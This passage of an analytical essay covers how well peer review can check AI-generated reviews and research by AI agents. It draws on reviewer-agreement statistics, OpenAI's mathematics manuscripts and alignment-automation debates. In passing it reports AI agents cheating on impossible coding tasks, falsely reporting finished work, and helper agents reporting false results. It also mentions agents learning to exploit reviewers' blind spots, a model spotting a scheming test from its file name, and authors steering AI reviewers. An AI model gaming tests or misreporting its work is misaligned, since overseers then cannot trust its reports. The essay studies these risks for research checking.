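This measure also can't distinguish two reviews that make the same criticism from two that merely sound alike. Kim and colleagues compared individual criticisms, which is better evidence for the second step, although they too gave all the models the same instructions.

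For the rewording test, Baumann and colleagues had a language model revise the 60 papers without any new experiments. The AI scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on the ten-point scale. Most changes were to style, but some revisions contained invented results, so the AI reviewers may have been responding to false content as well as to wording. Human reviewers did not score the revised papers, so we can't tell whether their scores would have risen less. Writing probably affects human readers too, given the link between clarity and citations at the *Journal of General Internal Medicine*.

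Baumann and colleagues reply that learning to please one human reviewer teaches an author little about the next, whereas a rewrite that impresses one AI model tends to impress others. Their results support this, since scores rose with all three reviewing models they tried. Some authors have already tried to steer AI reviewers, which most conferences forbid. In the blog post *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is*, Jessica Hullman objects that authors can game any automated rule that directs reviewers' attention, so there is no point in waiting for one they can't game. She would rather have designers state the assumptions behind each check and the behaviour it rewards.

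### Should an AI review predict the human decision?

The third step of the argument depends on treating human decisions as correct. Baumann and colleagues studied 8,015 ICLR 2026 papers that had both human and AI reviews. They found that average human scores predicted acceptance with an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.82, compared with 0.71 for average AI scores. An AUC of 0.5 is chance.

Factors other than judgement may explain much of that gap. About four in five reviews were not fully AI-generated, so the human average usually combined more reviews and was less noisy. Among the 1,850 papers with at least two reviews of each kind, the figures were 0.80 and 0.75, a gap less than half as large. The area chairs also saw these scores before deciding, so a score can predict a decision because it influenced that decision. If chairs gave less weight to reviews that looked AI-generated, those scores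 would predict decisions less well, however accurate they were. Reviewers may also have chosen the scores themselves and used the model only to write the text.

Agreement with individual reviewers is an even weaker test. In the sample of 60 papers, an AI score and a human score of the same paper correlated at 0.15, and two human scores correlated at 0.14, so by this test the AI models did about as well as another person. If one human score has a reliability of 0.14, even a perfect measure of what reviewers' scores have in common would correlate with it at only √0.14, or about 0.37.

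The two AI models' scores correlated with each other at 0.49. A standard correction for noise uses these three figures to estimate how closely the models' shared opinion matches the reviewers' shared opinion:

$$\frac{0.15}{\sqrt{0.49 \times 0.14}} \approx 0.57$$

This estimate is very rough because it comes from only 60 papers. It suggests that the models partly agree with human reviewers but also agree with each other about something else. That could be a shared bias toward a certain style of writing, or real merits and faults that people overlook, such as errors in the code. Comparing AI reviews with human decisions can't show which, because either would lower an AI reviewer's score.

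Kim and colleagues reject agreement with human verdicts as a standard for judging AI reviewers, partly because the two NeurIPS committees disagreed about half of the papers they accepted. Noisy verdicts make every AI reviewer look worse, but they can still show which is better if there are enough papers, so noise alone isn't a good reason to reject the standard. The more serious problem is that it rewards an AI reviewer for copying prejudices that human reviewers share.

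A fairer test would measure which reviews best predict the verdict of a second committee that had seen none of them. Reviews would no longer benefit from having influenced the decision, though they could still score well by sharing the committee's prejudices. This test would suit a conference that wants to know whether an AI review can replace a missing human one. To test whether reviews catch unsound papers, researchers can plant errors, as Litvak did, or check whether the criticisms are true, as Kim and colleagues did. Some checks, such as whether a cited paper exists, need no human verdict.

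NeurIPS is running an experiment on its 2026 reviews that avoids some of these problems. According to Baumann and colleagues, the conference randomly assigns volunteer reviewers to work without AI, with a language model they can use freely, or with one that follows a fixed structure. Area chairs then judge the reviews without knowing which group they came from. This will show which reviews the chairs find most useful, but finding out which are right would also require checking the criticisms against the papers.

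## What carries over to checking research done by AI

AI agents, which are language models that plan and carry out tasks largely by themselves, now write research papers as well as reviews. Checking these papers well matters most in alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute describe having AI agents do a growing share of this research as a leading proposal. They fear that reviewers would miss the agents' mistakes and developers would release a dangerous system they believed to be safe.

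### Is judging research easier than producing it?

Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, defended a version of that proposal in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). He claims that judging research takes less effort than producing it, so people could leave the producing to AI and concentrate on judging. He points out that football fans can see who is winning without being able to play, and that shoppers can compare phones they couldn't build.

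His evidence from science is the 2021 NeurIPS experiment. Writing a paper takes more than 1,000 hours by his estimate, and four reviews take about 12, yet the two committees agreed on 77 percent of their decisions. He adds that they agreed 94 percent of the time on which papers deserved a talk or spotlight.

Both percentages overstate the committees' consistency because they include agreement that would have happened by chance. Two committees deciding at random would have agreed on about 65 percent of accept-or-reject decisions and about 94 percent of higher-tier decisions, the same as the actual higher-tier figure. Almost all of the actual 94 percent came from papers that neither committee picked for the higher tier. At least one committee picked 51 papers, and both picked three of them.

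Leike's comparison of hours holds up better. If a single review has a reliability of 0.29, the averaging formula gives a reliability of 0.90 for the average of about 22 reviews. At three hours each, those reviews would take 66 hours, still far less than 1,000. But the result would be a precise measure of reviewers' opinions, which could be wrong. Leike limits his claim about NeurIPS to the task of writing a paper that gets in. Reviewers largely decide which papers get in, so their judgments of success at that task are partly correct by definition.

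John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, rejects the principle in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), where he argues against Paul Christiano, another defender of the principle. Wentworth's argument also starts with shopping.

1. If he picked an object in his house at random and researched it thoroughly, he would usually find faults he hadn't noticed but would have paid to avoid.
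2. Manufacturers have little reason to fix faults that buyers don't notice.
3. People who delegate alignment research won't know which faults to look for either.
4. They will therefore get research that is bad in ways they can't see.

A commenter on the post objects that buyers don't need a perfect product, only one worth the price, and that civilisation depends on people relying on work they couldn't do themselves. Which side is right may depend on what the buyer needs. A researcher looking for useful ideas can tolerate hidden faults in most of them, but for someone who needs to know that an AI system is safe, a single hidden fault may make the conclusion false.

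A different problem, raised by a reader of Leike's related essay *A minimal viable product for alignment*, is that choosing the research that most impresses reviewers also favours research that fools them. In a simple model, quality and reviewers' errors vary equally and follow bell curves, and a developer picks the paper with the best score out of 100. On average, that paper will be 1.8 standard deviations better than a typical one, and reviewers will overrate it by another 1.8. Choosing by score therefore finds better papers but makes their scores less trustworthy. Training an agent on reviewers' approval could be worse than choosing among finished papers, because the agent could learn which faults reviewers overlook.

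Leike concedes part of this. He expects that people can use an imperfect measure of research quality for a while before it stops working. He also accepts that deliberately deceptive work may be much harder to judge. If a program might contain a hidden trap, for example, rewriting it could take less effort than finding the trap. He leaves open how much easier it is to judge research than to do it when nobody can safely test the result.

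In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that the difficulty of checking AI research depends on the kind of research. He distinguishes three kinds: work that aims to improve a number, ordinary science and mathematics, and "conceptual" research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future. Experiments or formal proofs can test the first two, but people can check conceptual research only by thinking and arguing, and they often fail to agree. Much alignment research is experimental, so Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about checking it. He worries more about conceptual work, which includes judging from many experiments whether a system is safe.

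Peer-review evidence qualifies his optimism. Science earned its good record partly through later experiments, which a reviewer can't see. The SCORE project failed to replicate about half of the published findings it tested. Experiments can therefore protect a decision from a wrong finding only if someone runs them before the decision is made. A commenter on Wentworth's post argues similarly, about a medical paper, that a reader can look for clumsy fraud or suspicious statistics, but that a single paper rarely contains enough information to show that its result is correct.

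The studies of peer review can't settle the main dispute, because none of them compares the effort of producing a correct result with the effort of confirming it to the same standard. They do show how little a few hours of reading can guarantee, even when most authors are trying to get things right.

### Papers by AI agents

In 2025, three manuscripts by AI Scientist-v2, a system from the company Sakana, went through double-blind review at an ICLR workshop. One scored above the threshold for acceptance, and the developers withdrew it, as they had agreed to beforehand (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*).

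With three attempts, an acceptance could be due to luck. A paper rejected by one NeurIPS committee had a 14.9 percent chance of being accepted by the other. If three weak manuscripts each had that chance, at least one would get in 38 percent of the time. Workshops are usually less selective than the main conference, so the true chance was probably higher. The result shows that an AI system could write a paper good enough for some reviewers, but it gives little evidence of how often it could do so.

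In this case, at least, the number of attempts is public. Kirgis and colleagues warn that AI papers cost so little to generate that a developer could submit many, announce the acceptances and never mention the rejections. They also list Zochi, a system whose paper was accepted to the main proceedings of ACL, a leading language-processing conference, in 2025. People helped prepare that manuscript and answer its reviewers.

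Kirgis and colleagues designed a stricter test, which they call a shadow evaluation. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect that a model's input data have changed. An agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to answer each question, with $3,000 to spend on the model and additional money for computing. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's paper like a conference submission.

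Both authors rejected the agent's work, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all the programming and ran hundreds of experiments, but they relied on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets and abandoned their most ambitious ideas within ten hours. One tried a few methods that failed, and concluded that no method of that kind could work. When the researchers repeated that project with GPT-5.6 Sol, most of the same problems appeared.

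The experiment covered only two questions, too few to give a reliable success rate for AI research. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and might have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. Still, others can check the verdicts against the published materials, which include everything except the logs and the agent's paper from one project whose original was still confidential.

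The experiment is even narrower as evidence about reviewers. People who had spent months on a question recognised a bad answer to it. An ordinary reviewer with a few hours might have missed it, but nobody sent these papers to one. NeurIPS would have rejected both without review anyway, because they exceeded the nine-page limit.

The agents' reviews give some support to Leike's view. Each agent could send its draft to a copy of the model that saw only the PDF and a review form. Over about fifteen rounds of revision, this reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the criticisms that the human experts later made. The model therefore seems to have judged research better than it produced it. But its usual verdict was a weak rejection, milder than the experts', and Kirgis and colleagues point out that a reviewer who rejects everything would look just as good on two bad papers.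 One outside AI tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave that verdict too much weight.

### Mathematics with and without a formal proof

In mathematics, unlike most fields, researchers can write their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Proofs that haven't been checked this way are hard to review. OpenAI tried an internal model on ten research-level problems in February 2026 and acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that only experts could readily tell whether the proofs were correct.

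On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. About 42 percent of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and revised 14 others, as Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports. One of the three had a sign error that invalidated an argument, and the other two depended on the same error.

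Infobae credits outside experts with finding it, but Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says that OpenAI credited its own audit. The 17 corrected or withdrawn manuscripts are 2.4 percent of the 722, and that counts only the problems found within about a day. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, perhaps serious ones. Infobae reports that he is mainly concerned about the results without a Lean proof.

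If a result has a complete Lean proof, the computer checks the argument, and a reader only has to check that the definitions and the final statement say what the paper claims. The computer should catch a broken step such as a wrong sign. If a result has no complete Lean proof, an expert has to follow the whole argument. The 17 corrections don't measure the difference in error rates between these two groups, which would require checking a random sample from each equally carefully.

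Failed attempts also matter more for results without a Lean proof. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* explains that OpenAI published the results it judged significant enough. The number of problems the model failed to solve doesn't affect whether a formal proof is valid. But each additional attempt is another chance to produce a false proof that looks right, so unchecked results from a larger pool of attempts deserve more suspicion. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems that its model failed to solve.

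Formal proof does one of the four jobs of peer review, rejecting unsound work. It doesn't rank results by importance, make them readable or show who had the idea first. OpenAI had released ten earlier results in the summer, each with a Lean proof, in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. According to Scientific American, experts then found that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI gave no count of failures for that release.

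Bad writing can lead reviewers to reject correct work too. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a mathematician who found the manuscript on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Infobae reports that Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University told Scientific American he would probably have deleted some of the manuscripts if a stranger had emailed them to him. If the results are right, those would be false rejections.

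Mathematics still provides some of the best evidence for Leike's principle. According to Mint, OpenAI said its model took about 88 hours to develop a proposed solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about fluids, and 17 hours to formalise and verify it. But these are the company's own figures, and they come from a field where a machine can do the checking. Two mathematicians also accused OpenAI of using their data and ideas, which the company denies, and a formal proof can't resolve that dispute.

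### Research scored by results

Experimental AI research has no equivalent of Lean, but some of it can be scored automatically. Kirgis and colleagues list a 2026 project by Wen and colleagues in which several agents worked in parallel on weak-to-strong training, where a weaker model supervises a stronger one. A program scored the agents' methods by how well the trained model performed, so the scores didn't depend on whether a reviewer found the methods convincing. Wen and colleagues reported better results than a limited human comparison.

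The usual measure in this field is the performance gap recovered:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{strong model with weak supervision} - \text{weak model}}{\text{strong model with correct answers} - \text{weak model}}$$

Suppose the weak model scores 60 percent on a test, and the strong model would score 80 percent if trained on correct answers. If the strong model scores 75 percent when trained on the weak model's answers, the method has recovered 15 of the 20 points, or 0.75 of the gap.

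A score like this removes most of the disagreement between reviewers, because anyone who reruns the method should get nearly the same number. The score may still not be valid, because researchers use a weak model to stand in for people supervising an AI more capable than themselves, and a method could do well in the experiment but fail with those people. Bowkis and colleagues say that people still have to judge whether a result carries over from the experiment to real supervision. They also expect agents to start designing the measures themselves, in which case a flaw in one measure would affect all the research that uses it.

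The agent must also be unable to tamper with the score. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests in which Claude Opus 4.7, given coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, tried to cheat 45 percent of the time. A measured outcome is good evidence only if the people running the project keep the test data and the scoring program out of the agent's reach.

### Findings that probably carry over

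Reviewers will probably miss many errors in papers written by AI if they only read them. In the experiments with planted errors, reviewers typically reported a third or fewer, mainly because they had only a manuscript and little time. They would have the same handicap with an AI author. Reviewers also missed the invented references, most of them probably generated by language models, in NeurIPS papers.

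Reviewers can share a mistake no matter who wrote the paper, so their agreement doesn't show that an AI-written paper is correct either. The risk may be greater with AI-written papers, because the agent learned from the same literature as its reviewers and may make the mistakes they are least able to see.

It is less certain that reviewers will become careless as the load grows. The models described earlier assume this, but reviews at the large conferences show no clear decline, perhaps because the number of reviewers grew along with the number of papers. An AI agent, however, can write a hundred manuscripts without adding a human reviewer. Bowkis and colleagues expect people to miss more as volume grows, and cite research on automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. The prediction is reasonable, but they offer no measurements of people reviewing large amounts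 of AI research.

### Where AI research may differ

Human authors make different mistakes partly because they have different training, data and habits, but many AI agents are copies of one model. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the agents' errors will therefore be more alike, which could mislead anyone who combines evidence from several papers, even if each paper is sound on its own. They imagine ten papers that all find a new AI system safe but share an unproven assumption about how such systems work.

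Suppose, using invented numbers, that the system has a 50 percent chance of being unsafe before anyone studies it. A safe system always passes each of the ten studies, while an unsafe one passes each study half the time. If the studies are independent, ten passes reduce the chance that the system is unsafe to about 0.1 percent. Now suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the shared assumption is wrong, in which case even an unsafe system passes every study. Ten passes then leave a 9 percent chance that the system is unsafe, more than 90 times as high. Further studies that rely on the same assumption will barely reduce that figure.

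The mathematics is sound, but how similar agents' research errors are has to be measured. The closest measurements are of reviews, where two AI reviewers of the same paper made the same points several times as often as two people did. Kirgis and colleagues also saw much the same faults with models from two companies, which suggests that using a different model may not make the errors independent. Both findings support Bowkis and colleagues, but neither measures the errors in a large body of AI research.

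Reviewers may also be worse at spotting errors that no person would make, which Bowkis and colleagues call "alien". In their example, an agent tests whether a model is secretly scheming and saves the test in a file called "scheming_test.py". The model could read the file name and behave well because of it. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training on human approval makes the problem worse, because the errors that remain are mainly those that people overlook.

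So far, the known errors look familiar. A wrong sign is an old mistake in mathematics, and reviewers have complained for decades about small samples and overstated conclusions. This is weak evidence against Bowkis and colleagues, however, because people compiled the list, and if reviewers are bad at seeing alien errors, few will appear on it. Finding out whether reviewers miss such errors would require a check that doesn't depend on human judgement, such as formalising a random sample of proofs that experts had already approved.

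Reviewers of human work can also rely on what they know about the author. Carlsmith distinguishes judging a piece of research from judging the process that produced it. Someone who can't follow a string theory textbook can still consider its authors' reputations and whether other physicists reviewed it. A scientist who fakes data risks her career, and colleagues usually have good reason to think she is trying to find the truth. An AI agent has no career to lose, and its training may have rewarded it for seeming right.

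Bowkis and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing the same kind of impossible coding task 29 percent of the time. Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and code of agents doing ordinary research and found no attempt to hide or misrepresent an experiment in the final papers. Helper agents reported false results five times, and the main agent, which had instructions to check, caught them all. Neither study shows how often a dishonest report would get past a human reviewer. The company behind an agent also has a reputation to protect, which gave OpenAI a reason to withdraw faulty manuscripts quickly. An anonymous user who submits dozens of AI papers has much less to lose.

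The last difference is whether there is time to correct a mistake. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, until later experiments and theory corrected them. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research can't count on later correction. If reviewers wrongly conclude that a very capable AI system is safe, the company may release it, and the damage could be catastrophic before anyone finds the mistake.

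This argument depends on the consequences of an error, so it doesn't need a measured error rate. It also doesn't apply to most research. A wrong proof in OpenAI's collection did little harm before its withdrawal, and researchers can test many alignment methods on weaker systems first. Bowkis and colleagues accept that such tests are useful now but doubt that they will show how a much more capable system would behave. Reviewers' false accepts are therefore most serious in the final safety judgement, which is also the part that Carlsmith considers hardest to check.

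### When a smaller share of papers is sound

Acceptance can become a much worse guide to quality without any change in the reviewers. Suppose they pass 80 percent of sound papers and 30 percent of unsound ones. If $s$ is the share of submissions that are sound, the share of accepted papers that are sound is

$$\frac{0.8s}{0.8s + 0.3(1-s)}$$

If 30 of every 100 submissions are sound, reviewers accept 24 sound papers and 21 unsound ones, so 53 percent of accepted papers are sound. If only 5 are sound, reviewers accept 4 sound papers and about 28.5 unsound ones on average, so the share falls to 12 percent.

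The acceptance rate would give little warning, because it falls only from 45 to 32.5 percent, and the drop might even look like stricter reviewing. A conference that always accepts the same share of submissions would do worse, since it would have to lower its standard to fill the places.

The table shows the results if three independent committees must all pass a paper. It also shows the results with one committee if authors or agents learn to please reviewers and 60 percent of unsound papers pass.

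| Share of submissions that are sound | One committee | Three independent committees | One committee, 60% of unsound papers pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 53% | 89% | 36% |
| 5% | 12% | 50% | 7% |

Using three committees repairs much of the damage, but it triples the reviewing and lets through only about half of the sound papers. The benefit shrinks if the committees tend to miss the same errors. A check that rarely passes unsound work is far more valuable. Even if only 5 percent of submissions were sound, a check that passed 80 percent of sound papers and 1 percent of unsound ones would make 81 percent of accepted papers sound. Requiring a Lean proof with a carefully checked statement might achieve that, but ordinary reviewing is unlikely to.

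Nobody has measured what share of AI papers are sound. OpenAI selected its own manuscripts, and two rejected papers are too few to support an estimate. The share will also differ between a laboratory that filters its results and a paper mill that doesn't. As agents improve, it could rise above the human share, and the same formula would then give a higher share of sound papers among those accepted. If 60 percent of submissions were sound, 80 percent of accepted papers would be. An accepted AI paper could therefore be more or less likely to be sound than an accepted human one.

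### What makes AI research easier to check

Agents leave a record that human researchers don't. Kirgis and colleagues could read every request to the model and all the code the agents saved, so they could see when an agent dropped an idea and how little evidence it had at the time. Reviewers of human work seldom learn how many analyses the authors tried before the one they reported. But such logs are long, and Kirgis and colleagues admit they may have noticed the failures they expected more readily than others.

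Repeating the work also takes little effort. In the shadow evaluations, the agent supplied a single script that reproduced all its results, whereas outsiders could reproduce only about a quarter of the *Science* papers described earlier. But a script only repeats the original experiment, so it would also reproduce a result that came from badly chosen data. Repeating the entire project is more informative. A developer could give 20 fresh agents the same question, which would be impractical with human teams, and see how many reach the same answer, although all 20 could make the same mistake.

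A reviewer can also question an agent for as long as she likes, ask for every intermediate step and request new experiments the same day. Other models can help her. Leike cites an experiment in which criticisms written by a model helped people find 50 percent more flaws than they found alone. Criticisms from models need checking too. According to the Information Age article, GPT-5.6 Sol dismissed at least one high-profile result as "a serious hallucination" when asked about OpenAI's manuscripts. Without a Lean proof or an expert audit, the reader can't tell whether the manuscript or the criticism is wrong.

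That makes it important to measure how good the checkers are. Carlsmith suggests planting subtle mistakes in research and testing whether AI assistance helps people find the ones they missed at first. Bowkis and colleagues propose a contest in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers and another team uses its own agents to try to find them. Both also suggest using completed research that a model has not seen in training, because the correct answers are already known.

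A team can also use planted errors to estimate how many real ones remain. Suppose it plants 100 errors in a collection of AI papers, and the checkers find 60 of them along with 12 real ones. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the checkers found about 60 percent of the real errors too, so the papers contained about 20 and about 8 remain.

The estimate depends heavily on that condition. If training has left agents making mainly the errors that people overlook, the checkers might find only 20 percent of the real errors. Finding 12 errors would then imply a total of 60, with 48 still in the papers. Errors that an agent plants to fool the checkers would probably be a better guide than errors that a person invents, but may still differ from the ones agents make by accident.
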